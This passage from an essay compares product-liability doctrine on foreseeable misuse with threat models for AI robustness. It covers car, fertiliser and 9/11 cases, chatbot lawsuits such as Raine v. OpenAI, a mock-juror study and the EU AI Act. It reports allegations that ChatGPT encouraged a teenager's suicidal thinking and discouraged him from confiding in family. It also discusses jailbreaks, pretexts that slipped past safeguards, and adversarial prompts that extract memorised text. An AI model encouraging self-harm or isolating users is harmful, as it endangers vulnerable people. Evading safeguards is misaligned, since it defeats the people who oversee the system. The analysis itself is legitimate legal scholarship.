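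Now suppose that in nine out of ten of these accidents, the victim had broken a rule against standing behind the machine. A maker who counts only accidents in which the victim followed the rule would put the benefit of the mirrors at $50 and leave them off. The decision changes only because the maker has defined most of the accidents as misuse.

A precaution can also have side effects. The attack-resistant classifier that Gilmer and colleagues discussed, for example, makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Courts take such side effects into account. In *Barker*, the court discussed an earlier case about a fuel tank that exploded in a crash. Moving the tank might have prevented that explosion, but the jury also had to consider whether the new position would have created a greater danger in more common accidents.

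The formula gives a clear answer only when someone can estimate P. Accident records can help estimate it for careless workers, but they are less useful for deliberate attacks because an attacker may exploit a weakness that nobody has used before.

### How judges explain the line to jurors

Juries usually get a short instruction on foreseeable use. The New Mexico Supreme Court's *Foreseeable risk of injury; misuse* (2025) contains the state's instruction 13-1403, which judges ordinarily give in every product liability case. Under it, a supplier must consider foreseeable risks only when someone uses the product "for a purpose or in a manner which could reasonably be foreseen". The supplier isn't liable if an unforeseeable risk or misuse caused the injury. The current wording applies to all cases pending or filed on or after December 31, 2025.

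The official commentary on the instruction says jurors should focus on whether the supplier could have foreseen the risk, not on how much the user was to blame. If the use and its risk were foreseeable, the injured person doesn't have to show that anyone foresaw the particular harm. The commentary explicitly follows *Larsen* and notes that the Seventh Circuit overruled *Evans* in 1977.

Some uses are so unlikely that a judge should not let the jury decide whether they were foreseeable. The commentary's example is a 1987 case in which someone used a strap made for holding tyres to tie luggage to a roof rack. For less extreme cases, the New Mexico Supreme Court sets no numerical threshold for how likely a misuse must be. Two juries could therefore hear the same evidence and draw the line in different places, which could not happen with a limit on how much an image can be changed.

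### Louisiana's narrower rule

Louisiana's Products Liability Act of 1988 covers only a "reasonably anticipated use", meaning one that the maker should expect of an ordinary person in similar circumstances. The Fifth Circuit explained in *Kampen v. American Isuzu Motors, Inc.* (1998) that the legislature meant this to be narrower than foreseeable use. The state's earlier law had covered foreseeable misuse even when it went against the maker's instructions. People might well stand on the back of a folding chair, but a state court decided that under the 1988 Act the maker need not anticipate this, because the danger is obvious.

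Ralph Kampen raised the front of his daughter's car with the jack supplied with it, then put his head and shoulders underneath to look for the source of a noise. The jack collapsed, and the car broke both his collarbones. He hadn't read the owner's manual, which said to use the jack only for changing tyres and never to get beneath the car.

The result depended on how the judges described what Kampen did. The maker plainly anticipated that people would use the jack to lift a car. It is much less clear that it anticipated someone using the jack to hold a car above his body, against an explicit warning. A majority of the three judges who first heard the case chose the simpler description. The full court reheard it and considered everything Kampen did that bore on the risks a designer should consider, which included crawling under the car but not the brand of shirt he was wearing. It upheld the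 judgment for Isuzu.

The Fifth Circuit also held that Kampen's state of mind was irrelevant. If the jack had collapsed when he planned to crawl under the car but had not yet done so, he would have used it only to lift the car. This is the opposite of drawing the line by origin, because the court considered what a person did with the product, not why.

The warning worked somewhat like a threat model, because the maker had stated in advance which use it excluded. Under Louisiana's earlier law, a warning alone would not have relieved the maker of responsibility for a foreseeable misuse. If it had, makers could have reduced their liability by adding warnings instead of improving the product.

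Coding requests like those in the Fable 5 dispute raise the same difficulty. The scope of a claim that a model "handles coding requests safely" depends on whether searching for flaws counts as debugging or as preparation for an attack.

### Fertiliser in a bomb

Barker and Kampen made mistakes, but neither meant to hurt anyone. On February 26, 1993, terrorists exploded a bomb in the car park beneath the World Trade Center, killing six people. The building's owner, the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, sued the companies that allegedly made the fertilisers in the bomb, ammonium nitrate and urea.

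The Port Authority argued that the makers knew about the danger and could have reduced it. A process patented in 1968 made ammonium nitrate non-detonable by adding 5% to 10% of another fertiliser, at little extra cost. Deterring bombers was one stated purpose of making the patent available, and since 1985 any company could use the process for free. Protesters had bombed a University of Wisconsin building with ammonium nitrate. Several European countries had restricted such fertilisers, and Peru banned sales of both kinds in 1992 because guerrillas were using them in explosives.

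The trial judge dismissed the claim before it reached a jury, even assuming that all these allegations were true. The Third Circuit upheld the dismissal in *Port Auths. of NY & NJ v. Arcadian Corp* (1999), under both New Jersey and New York law. It gave several reasons, only some of which depended on whether anyone could have foreseen the attack.

New Jersey law holds makers responsible for misuse and alteration only if it is *objectively foreseeable*, meaning that the industry, given its general experience when it made the product, could reasonably have anticipated it. Remote or theoretical possibilities don't qualify, and neither does something that one particular maker happened to foresee. The Third Circuit treated the makers' alleged knowledge of earlier bombs as that kind of individual foresight. It agreed with the trial judge that one accidental explosion 50 years earlier, one terrorist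 attack in the United States almost 30 years earlier and scattered attacks abroad did not make such a bombing more than a remote possibility.

This is probably the weakest part of the decision. The patent, the European restrictions and the proposed American laws were public, and the industry had allegedly fought those proposals. They look like evidence of what the whole industry knew, not of what one company privately feared. At a hearing, the trial judge said he couldn't believe a jury would deny recovery on these facts. The Third Circuit replied that he was only guessing what a jury would do, not saying that the law allowed recovery. But his guess suggests ordinary people might well have found the attack foreseeable.

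**Alteration.** The fertiliser was safe for its intended purpose and became explosive only when the terrorists mixed it with other chemicals. Under both states' laws, the maker of a raw material that isn't dangerous in itself generally has no duty to stop a buyer from making it dangerous. New York goes further and releases the maker after a substantial alteration, even a foreseeable one. The judges cited a case in which someone had put cyanide into Tylenol capsules and returned them to a shop's shelves. Although the same thing had happened four years earlier, the court in that case found no duty to design the product against criminal tampering.

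The judges also held that the terrorists' actions were a *superseding cause*, an independent event that breaks the causal link between the maker's conduct and the harm. Another appeals court had reached the same conclusion about the fertiliser in the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. The Port Authority argued that the makers should at least have told dealers to check what buyers wanted the fertiliser for. The judges found no legal basis for such a duty and doubted that a warning would have stopped such determined attackers.

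The judges added that it would be "grossly unfair" to make the companies anticipate and prevent this use of their products. They quoted a New Jersey decision in which the test of duty is "Fairness, not foreseeability alone". This test gives a judge more discretion than a purely factual question about what the industry knew.

William Hoeveler, one of the three judges, agreed with the outcome but warned that it rested largely on the lack of foreseeability, which he called a "slender and temporal reed". More attacks and a continued failure to use available safeguards might eventually create a new duty. His warning applies to the reasoning on foreseeability and causation, but not to the New York rule on alteration, which would protect the makers regardless of how many bombs people built.

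### Crimes that a company should expect

A few years later, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York reached a different result in *In Re September 11 Litigation* (2003), which concerned another attack on the same buildings. The plaintiffs sued airlines, security companies, the owners of the World Trade Center and Boeing. The airlines and security companies argued that they owed no duty of care to people on the ground, because no terrorist had previously flown a hijacked plane into a building to destroy it.

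Judge Alvin Hellerstein disagreed. He held that a defendant doesn't have to foresee exactly how harm will occur. Airlines screened passengers to prevent hijackings, and they could foresee that a hijacked plane might crash and kill people below. He acknowledged that courts must not judge a defendant "with the wisdom born of the event". As in Kampen's case, foreseeability depended largely on how specifically the court described the danger, because a suicide attack on a skyscraper was new but a crash after a hijacking was a familiar risk.

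He distinguished the fertiliser cases on the ground that the fertiliser makers could not control who bought their product or what buyers did with it, whereas the airlines and security companies decided who boarded and what they carried. This reasoning gives some support to threat models based on access, because it ties responsibility to the points where a company could have stopped the attacker.

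The claims against Boeing were closer to ordinary product liability. Victims and their families argued that weak cockpit doors had let the hijackers take over two of the planes. Under Virginia law, which governed some of these claims, a maker's duty extends to reasonably foreseeable misuse. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York let most of the claims against Boeing proceed, but it ruled only on whether the allegations were sufficient and did not find any company at fault.

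According to Claims Journal (2012), Hellerstein later ruled that a different chain of events was too remote, outside United Airlines' "range of apprehension". The leaseholder of a third building, Tower 7, had sued United over security at the Portland airport, where some of the hijackers began their journey. Those hijackers then passed through another airline's screening in Boston and crashed that airline's plane into one of the towers, whose collapse brought down Tower 7.

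Car theft is a more common crime, and courts have become more willing to consider it foreseeable. FindLaw's *A Recent Hearing on September 11 Tort Cases Raises Difficult Questions* says that people injured by a fleeing car thief at one time could never win a claim against an owner who left the keys in the car. Many states now let such claims go to a jury.

Lawsuits against Hyundai and Kia raise the question of foreseeable misuse for manufacturers. Many of the cars they sold in the United States from 2011 to 2022 had no engine immobiliser, a device that prevents the engine from starting without the right key. The law firm Dechert dates a wave of thefts to late 2020, when a group of teenagers known as the "Kia Boyz" posted videos showing how to steal certain models. The videos let people with no special skill copy a method somebody else had found, as a public jailbreak does.

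In 2023 a federal judge let several hundred insurers pursue claims worth more than $1 billion against Hyundai and Kia. He found they had adequately argued that the lack of anti-theft devices in 14.3 million cars made thefts foreseeable, according to Claims Journal's *Hyundai, Kia Must Face Insurers’ Lawsuits over Vehicle Thefts* (2023). A divided appeals court let negligence claims by cities in Ohio and Wisconsin continue, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kia, Hyundai Must Continue Defending Cities’ Negligence Claims* (2025). The same court asked New York's highest court whether carmakers owe a duty of care in such cases under New York law. But *Hyundai and Kia Theft Lawsuits Aren't Over* reports that a federal trial judge ruled that Ohio law bars negligence claims by five Ohio cities.

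There is strong evidence that a safer design was feasible. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Settlement with Hyundai and Kia* says that almost every other new car of the period had an immobiliser as standard, including the same Hyundai and Kia models in Canada and Europe. The Port Authority had also pointed to safer products abroad, but it could not show that bombings were nearly as common as car theft. In a settlement announced in December 2025, the two companies agreed to put immobilisers in all future cars they sell in the United States (Georgia Consumer Protection Division, 2025), but a settlement doesn't decide what the law requires.

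### Blaming the victim or insuring everyone

Calling something "misuse" suggests that the user is at fault. In *The Misuse of Product Misuse* (2019), Robert Adler, then a member of the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, and Andrew Popper, a law professor, argue that manufacturers exploit this to blame victims for behaviour that any designer could have predicted. They cite research that attributes most accidents to forgetfulness, distraction and similar lapses rather than deliberate risk-taking.

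Courts distinguish unreasonable use from unforeseeable use. Putting a hand under a lawn mower to clear out grass is careless, but people predictably do it, so a maker should design for it. Most child poisonings happen because an adult left a product within reach, which is why US law requires protective packaging for dangerous household products. If regulators could act only on injuries from "proper" use, many product safety rules would be invalid.

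Adler and Popper focus mainly on regulators, who can require a safer product without deciding who should pay for a past injury. They accept that a maker should not have to guard against highly reckless misuse that nobody could foresee. In one of their examples, some teenagers bit into brightly coloured packets of liquid laundry detergent on a dare, while thousands of children under five did so because the packets looked like sweets. Only the teenagers knew what they were doing, but a packet that is harder to bite open would protect both groups.

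Makers have two main replies. One is that users also need a reason to be careful. Adler and Popper quote the Mississippi Supreme Court, which reasoned that customers would have less incentive to use products properly if they could always recover damages. This argument is more convincing for property damage than for serious injuries, which people already have good reason to avoid.

The other reply is that liability without limits would turn makers into insurers, who pay for every injury regardless of fault. The Eighth Circuit and the Supreme Court of California shared this concern, and both stressed that makers are not insurers even as they widened the duty to design for foreseeable use. In the car-theft litigation, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce filed a brief in 2024 opposing any duty to prevent other people's crimes "based solely on foreseeability".

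The Chamber has a point, since almost any crime is foreseeable once someone has committed it. If foreseeability were enough, every maker of kitchen knives would be liable for stabbings. But courts already limit liability by weighing risk against utility, and a knife that can't stab anyone might not cut vegetables either. The makers' argument is weaker when competitors already use a cheap precaution, and stronger when juries rely on hindsight, because jurors see the injured person in court but not the people who benefited from the cheaper design.

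### Courts and threat models compared

A threat model and a court's definition of foreseeable use both determine which failures count against a product, but in different ways.

| | Threat model | Court |
|---|---|---|
| Who fixes the line | The researcher or maker who makes the claim | Judges and juries, within limits set by statutes and earlier cases |
| When | Before testing, if the claim is to mean anything | After an injury, though often by reference to what the industry knew earlier |
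| Evidence | Attacks that stay within the permitted actions | Accident records, industry experience, competitors' designs and the cost of precautions |
| Intent | Defines the attacker's goal, but a permitted input counts whoever sends it | Often irrelevant to whether a use was foreseeable, but a third party's crime may break the chain of causation |
| Form | Decisive if the model limits how much an input may change | Matters when someone has substantially altered the product |
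| Likelihood | Irrelevant to a worst-case claim | Central to foreseeability and to weighing risk against utility |
| One failure | Refutes a worst-case claim | Does not by itself prove a defect |

The biggest difference is who decides what to exclude. A maker can write a threat model that leaves out whatever its product handles badly, and its claim may still be true, though narrow. In most of these cases, the maker could not narrow its legal duty that way. General Motors argued that its duty did not cover crashes because it did not intend its cars to crash, an argument that succeeded in *Evans* but failed in *Larsen*.

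A maker can widen its responsibility more easily than it can narrow it. In earlier cases, carmakers had promoted windscreens as "shatter-proof", and the windscreens then broke and cut people. The Seventh Circuit distinguished those cases because General Motors had never promised that its station wagon would protect a driver in a side collision. A company that advertises a product as robust without stating a threat model may therefore have to defend a broader claim in court than its engineers tested.

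A threat model fixed in advance makes clear what would refute the claim, but it can't cover an attack nobody thought of. Courts rule after the harm, so they can respond to new kinds of harm, but the maker may not know where the line was until someone has crossed it. As Hoeveler warned, each attack makes the next one easier to foresee, so a design that was defensible when the first videos about stealing cars appeared might not be defensible two years later, even if the product hasn't changed.

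A court would probably treat snow on a road sign the way the Eighth Circuit treated collisions, as something a sign-reading camera will inevitably encounter. The two identical stickers would raise the same question about the camera's design. If the planted one caused a crash, the maker could also argue that a criminal was responsible. That argument would be fairly strong for the first such attack, but much weaker if instructions had spread online and competitors' cameras could already read the sign. There may be no camera that handles the sign lying on the ground better, so an injured driver would have to show that the maker should have taken some other precaution, such as using a map of sign locations.

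## AI lawsuits and an experiment with mock jurors

Lawsuits over AI systems raise the same question that General Motors faced over crashes. The injured person or their family describes an ordinary use of the product, and the company calls it misuse. Few of these cases have reached trial, so the public record consists mainly of each side's arguments.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. In their *First Amended Complaint*, they allege that GPT-4o, the model Adam used, encouraged his suicidal thinking, gave him harmful information and discouraged him from confiding in his family.

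The parents rely on both of California's tests for a design defect. Under the consumer-expectations test, they argue that nobody would expect a chatbot to become a minor's confidant and then help him harm himself, or expect its safety features to weaken in normal use. Under the risk-utility test, they argue that a safer design was feasible because OpenAI had already used it. ChatGPT originally refused to discuss self-harm. According to the parents, OpenAI replaced that rule in May 2024 with an instruction to stay in the conversation, and in February 2025 it removed self-harm from its list of disallowed content. They say it kept firm refusals for requests that would infringe copyright. They also say that Adam used the product "in a reasonably foreseeable manner" and that his death was not an "unforeseen edge case".

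OpenAI answered in November 2025. Its central argument, quoted by Futurism, was that any cause of the death lay at least partly in Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations as Potential Cause* lists the rules that OpenAI said he had broken: he needed a parent's permission to use ChatGPT, and the terms of use prohibited using it for self-harm or bypassing its safety measures. OpenAI also cited a term telling users not to treat the chatbot's output as their only source of facts, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

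OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT caused the death. It said that Adam had shown serious risk factors for years before he used the product, and that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis services or trusted people more than 100 times. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports that the company also argued that he deliberately bypassed the safety filters by disguising his intentions. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the family quoted selected parts of the chats, and that the company gave the court the transcripts under seal to provide context. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

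The court proceedings have so far dealt mostly with organisation. In January 2026 a San Francisco judge grouped the Raine case with other suits against OpenAI. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) puts the total at 13. In July, Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that there were about two dozen suits, that lawyers expected at least 50, and that the litigation could last for years. In August Judge Ethan Schulman appointed the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Tech Justice Law, which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits in October. None of these steps decided whether Adam's use of ChatGPT was misuse.

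### An attack or a foreseeable use?

Using ChatGPT without a parent's permission and talking to it about suicide both break OpenAI's rules, but neither is an attempt to make the system fail. A company with hundreds of millions of users can expect some of them to be teenagers and some to be in distress. OpenAI has a stronger argument when it says that Adam disguised his intentions. If he gave a false reason because he knew that ChatGPT would otherwise refuse to answer, the message was an adversarial input by origin, although it looked like ordinary conversation.

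A deliberate attack can still be one that the maker should expect, as with vandalism of road signs. By then, people had spent more than two years publishing prompts that get past ChatGPT's safeguards. OpenAI had also written a rule against bypassing those safeguards, which suggests it expected some people to try.

The Raines allege more specifically that one of ChatGPT's replies gave Adam the pretext that later got past its safeguards. If the transcripts confirm this, OpenAI will find it hard to call his next message unforeseeable. The Raines also allege that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with over 90% confidence. If so, the pretext did not get past every part of the system. OpenAI could reply that a flag on one message doesn't show the purpose of another, which is one reason the full transcripts matter.

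The effect of the terms of use depends on the state. Under Louisiana's narrower rule, an explicit warning helped the maker of the car jack that injured Ralph Kampen. California's standard jury instruction on misuse is harder to satisfy, because the maker must prove that the misuse was so extraordinary that nobody could reasonably have foreseen it, and that it should count as the sole cause of the harm. A user's breach of the terms doesn't prove either point. OpenAI could still argue that Adam's conduct should reduce what it has to pay, because California juries can divide fault between the parties.

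The 100 or more referrals to outside help, if the figure is right, support an average-case claim that ChatGPT often responded well, but they don't rebut a complaint about the replies that went wrong. The parents also say OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can degrade over a long conversation, which they describe as the ordinary way to use the product. Users may therefore trigger some failures without disguising their requests, and a benchmark that submits one prompt at a time, like MLCommons', would not find those failures.

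### Victims who never used the chatbot

OpenAI makes a different argument about foreseeability when a user is accused of harming someone else. A woman has sued the company in a Florida federal court, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. In its September 2026 motion to dismiss, described in Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack. A ruling on the motion would decide only whether the claims can proceed.

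The makers of the fertiliser in the World Trade Center bomb won with a similar argument. But they lost contact with their product once they had sold it, whereas OpenAI's system receives every message and produces every reply. That makes OpenAI more like the airlines in the September 11 litigation, which screened each passenger. Still, controlling the replies doesn't mean the company knew of a plan. It had little to act on if the shooter asked questions that a student or a hunter might ask, but its argument is much weaker if he described what he intended to do.

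*The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. In an 83-page complaint, the state alleges that ChatGPT is a dangerous product that contributed to mass shootings and suicides. The Florida Attorney General also wants the court to hold Altman personally liable.

Another pair of cases concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. A state case is about whether ChatGPT contributed to her death, and a federal case is about whether it contributed to his (Daily Journal, 2026). In April a federal judge refused to pause the federal case while the state court dealt with the other. OpenAI can argue that Soelberg broke its terms of use, but his breach does not make his mother at fault for her own death. In her case OpenAI would need a different defense, such as showing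 that his crime broke the chain of causation.

The clearest rulings so far concern other defences. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reported that a judge in an earlier case against the companion service Character.AI let most claims proceed and rejected the company's free-speech argument at that stage. The company later settled. Section 230 protects websites from liability for what their users post, and Stan adds that courts have refused to apply it to chatbots. These rulings make it easier to sue over a chatbot's answers, but they don't determine which uses its maker should have foreseen.

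### Benavides v. Tesla

A jury has decided a case about misuse of a driver-assistance system. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a junction at the end of the road and struck a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, nobody had tampered with the road or the car. Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame, because he had taken his eyes off the road and was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control. The plaintiffs argued that the company let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for, did too little to check that they were paying attention, and advertised Autopilot in a way that encouraged them to trust it too much.

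On August 1, 2025, the federal jury in Miami found that Tesla had sold a defective design and had failed to warn drivers adequately. It assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. Of about $129 million in compensation, Tesla's share was

0.33 × $129 million ≈ $43 million.

The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate anyone. Tesla said it would appeal, and at the end of the month it asked the trial judge to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

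The jurors were free to find both misuse and a defect, and they did. Tesla had once dismissed the experiment with stickers on the road, arguing that a driver should always be ready to take over. The same reasoning may have reduced the company's share of the fault in *Benavides*, but did not eliminate it. A verdict doesn't bind other courts, and jurors don't publish their reasons, so this one is better evidence of how juries may treat inattentive drivers than of what the law requires.

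### How mock jurors divided the blame

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, studied how people divide fault when an AI system is involved. They recruited 199 participants in the United States and gave each of them two of four invented cases, all with a loss of $100,000:

- A fan makes fake recordings of an influencer's voice, and an unknown scammer uses one to extort money from the influencer's husband.
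- A man with a kidney condition follows a diet that a friend got from a chatbot, adds the friend's advice to fast, and falls ill.
- An editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel to a chatbot, which later reproduces long excerpts for strangers.
- A restaurant owner asks an AI system to repair a slow website, and it deletes data belonging to another business on the same server.

The experiment had three phases. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the AI's user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI system itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and can't be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. In the last phase, participants learned legal rules that turn shares of fault into money and divided the fault once more while a calculator displayed the result.

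Before starting, participants learned that an action counts as legal fault only if a careful person would have acted differently, the harm would probably not have happened otherwise, and the harm was foreseeable. To explain foreseeability, the researchers asked participants to imagine the same action in a slightly different context, with another person, time or place. If the same or a very similar harm would still be reasonably foreseeable, the action met this test. Their example was a surgeon who operates with unwashed hands, since anyone could expect an infection. Foreseeability depended on what reasonable observers could foresee, not on what the people involved knew. This resembles the objective foreseeability that the Third Circuit applied to the fertiliser makers.

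Participants still had to decide how broadly to describe an action, as the judges did in Kampen's case. One participant gave the author of the leaked novel 20% of the fault. In the last phase, the facts of the case stayed the same, but this participant learned that a victim with any fault would receive nothing, and lowered the author's share to zero. The participant explained that, on reflection, the author could not have foreseen what the editor would do.

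#### Where the AI's share went

Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks in both cases, 69 (36%) assigned some fault to the AI system in at least one. Participants did so more often when the AI had contributed directly to the harm. They assigned it some fault in 40% of responses about the novel and 37% of those about the deleted data, compared with 16% for the fake recording and 10% for the diet.

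When participants could no longer blame the AI, its share often went to people other than the company that deployed it. Three participants started with the same division for the leaked novel and then revised it differently:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| First participant's revision | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second participant's revision | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
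| Third participant's revision | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The first participant moved all of the AI's 15 points to the company. The second divided them among the other three parties in proportion to their existing shares. The third moved blame to the author and the editor, and reduced the company's share.

Nguyen and colleagues call this movement *blame leakage* and measure it in two ways. If a is the AI's original share, and Δ is the change in another party's share, the absolute leakage is

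Δ(victim) + Δ(user) = a − Δ(company).

For the three participants above, it is 0, 8 and 25 points. By this measure, blame leaked in 73% of the 97 responses that had blamed the AI. The second measure counts leakage only if the victim and user end up with more blame than proportional scaling would give them. Of the three revisions, only the third participant's meets this condition, and the overall figure is 27%.

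The 73% figure depends on the assumption that the company should answer for everything its AI does. That assumption is defensible, since an employer generally answers for an employee's mistakes at work, but it is one of the questions in dispute. The 27% figure doesn't depend on it and is the safer estimate of how often people actively shifted blame. Even that figure may include some ordinary changes of mind, because no comparison group divided the blame a second time without being told to leave out the AI.

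The shift could cost a victim a lot of money. If each defendant pays only its own share and the editor has no money, the author would collect $55,000 from the company under the first participant's revision and $30,000 under the third's.

#### What the experiment can say about hostile use

In all four cases, the user of the AI meant no harm. The scammer did, but the police never found him, and participants could not assign him any fault. The experiment therefore did not test whether jurors would blame the AI or its maker less if the user had attacked the system or bypassed a safeguard.

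A theory of blame that Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe published in 2014 suggests that jurors might assign more fault to a user who intended the harm. Nguyen and colleagues tested a version of it that ranks people by whether they caused the harm, whether they intended it, and whether they should and could have prevented it, with anyone who intended the harm at the top. The cases did not cover intended harm, but the ranking worked fairly well on the lower levels. When it placed one person who had contributed to the harm above another, participants gave the higher-ranked person at least as much fault 84% of the time. But two people at the same level received shares within ten points of each other only 37% of the time. The theory is better at predicting who gets more blame than how much each person gets. A follow-up could keep the harm and the company's precautions the same and change only the user's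 purpose.

Nguyen and colleagues cite an earlier study by Awad and colleagues, which found that people blamed a human driver more than an automated one when both made mistakes. The *Benavides* jury also assigned more of the fault to the human driver. Nguyen's participants read a paragraph about each case and decided alone, whereas real jurors hear weeks of evidence and deliberate together. All the participants had a university degree, so they may not resemble a typical jury.

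#### Making the company pay the user's share

Nguyen and colleagues use their results to argue for *joint and several liability* when companies and users have both been careless with generative AI. Under this rule, a victim can collect from either defendant the full amount that both owe. In the third participant's division, the author could collect $75,000 from the company even if the editor had no money. The rule would not help the victim when participants moved the AI's share only to the victim, as they did in 24% of the responses that had blamed the AI.

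One objection is that jurors might find an innocent company slightly at fault so that somebody can pay the victim. The experiment tested this by teaching some participants rules under which a small change in fault makes a large difference to compensation. Only 10 of 258 responses crossed the critical threshold after participants learned such a rule, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group. One participant lowered a victim's share of the fault from 50% to 49%, just enough for him to receive compensation. Together, the rules increased the proportion of outcomes that favoured the victim by 3.9 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 0.3 to 7.6.

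The effect seems small, but with so few crossings, the estimate for each rule is imprecise. For joint and several liability, it ranges from a fall of 6.4 points to a rise of 7.5. Participants also didn't face a real victim. The results make the objection somewhat less worrying but don't rule it out.

### Prompts as evidence in copyright cases

In copyright cases, the parties dispute whether an output that somebody worked to obtain counts as evidence. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 and attached 100 examples of GPT-4 reproducing long passages from its articles. In a February 2024 motion, OpenAI said that the newspaper had "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products". According to OpenAI, this person needed tens of thousands of attempts, exploited a bug and used deceptive prompts that broke the terms of use. OpenAI argued that normal people don't use its products this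 way. The Times replied that it had simply used the product to look for evidence of copying, in part by entering the opening words of its own articles.

In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein let the newspaper's main infringement claims go forward. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the ruling did not settle whether the prompts were a fair test. No court has adopted OpenAI's description of the prompting as hacking.

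How much the prompting matters depends on what the examples are meant to prove. One long, exact passage is strong evidence that the model can reproduce the articles, provided that the prompt didn't contain the passage. Whether it took one attempt or 10,000 makes little difference, much as in a challenge to a worst-case claim. The number of attempts matters a great deal if the examples are meant to show that readers use ChatGPT to avoid paying for the newspaper, because that claim concerns average use. If 100 examples took 20,000 attempts, an invented figure consistent with OpenAI's account, each example took 200 attempts on average, and few people would do that to read one article.

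In *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), Judge Vince Chhabria used evidence from adversarial prompts in the opposite way. Thirteen authors had sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. Chhabria noted that even prompts designed to make the models repeat their training data produced no more than about 50 words from any of the books, and he concluded that people could not use Llama to read them in any meaningful way. He ruled for Meta on the main claim about training, largely because the authors had not presented enough evidence of harm to the market for their work, but he stressed that the ruling did not make all such training lawful.

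The artificial prompts helped Meta, because ordinary users are unlikely to find whole chapters if a determined search finds only short fragments. OpenAI objects to the same kind of search because it succeeded. The two positions are compatible, since a successful search is weak evidence of how often ordinary users get the same result. But a company that accepts adversarial prompts as a fair test of what its model has memorised when they find nothing must also accept them when they find something. A failed search is also weak evidence if its methods were weak, as the tests of defences against jailbreaks showed.

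### Is tricking a model hacking?

Legal scholars had considered the word "hack" before OpenAI used it against the Times. *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (Calo, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) examined the main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. Three of the scholars had also worked on the stickers that made a classifier misread a stop sign. Congress wrote the Act with break-ins in mind, but someone who puts a sticker on a sign never enters a computer. The scholars argued that it was unclear whether such a trick counted as hacking under the Act.

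They worried that if the law doesn't cover tricks, some harmful attacks may go unpunished, and companies may have too little reason to make their systems resistant. They also worried that if it covers too many, researchers may stop testing systems for fear of prosecution. The Times's prompts are a good example of the second problem. A newspaper that wants to know whether a model has copied its work has to try to make the model reproduce it, and so does a researcher studying memorisation.

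The Supreme Court later narrowed part of the Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police officer had taken money to look up a number plate in a database he was allowed to use for work. The Court held that his improper purpose did not mean he had exceeded his authorised access. Someone who sends deceptive prompts from their own ChatGPT account seems closer to that officer than to someone who breaks into a system. The Court left open whether limits that exist only in a contract or policy can determine what access is authorised, so the terms of use might still matter. Breach of contract is a separate question from hacking, and whether the company should have foreseen the prompt is separate from both.

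*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Dean Ball, 2025) proposes protecting developers from some of these lawsuits. Private bodies licensed by the government would certify developers that meet their safety standards. In return, those developers would be protected from liability when customers misuse their models. The argument is that a developer can't control what millions of customers do, and that standards set in advance are more predictable than verdicts reached years after an injury.

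This proposal and the one from Nguyen and colleagues would lead to very different results. Suppose a careless user with no money is 80% at fault for a $100,000 loss and the developer is 20% at fault. The victim would receive $100,000 from the developer under joint and several liability, and $20,000 if each defendant paid only its own share. If the law treated the user's conduct as misuse and protected the developer completely, the victim would receive nothing.

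A shield of this kind would therefore make the definition of misuse even more important. If misuse meant any breach of the terms of use, developers could extend their protection by adding terms, and a 16-year-old without a parent's permission would fall outside their responsibility from the first message. Limiting the definition to uses the developer could not reasonably have prevented would be fairer to victims. But courts would then have to decide in each case what the developer should have foreseen, so the shield would remove less of the uncertainty it was meant to address.

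## Statutes and engineering standards

A legislature can settle part of that question before anyone is hurt. The European Union tried to in its AI Act of 2024, which places its strictest requirements on *high-risk* systems, such as those that rank job applicants, assess creditworthiness or form part of a medical device.

### Accidents and attacks under Article 15

Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires a high-risk system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Article 15(5) requires resilience to attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter the system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. It mentions adversarial examples, which it describes as inputs "designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

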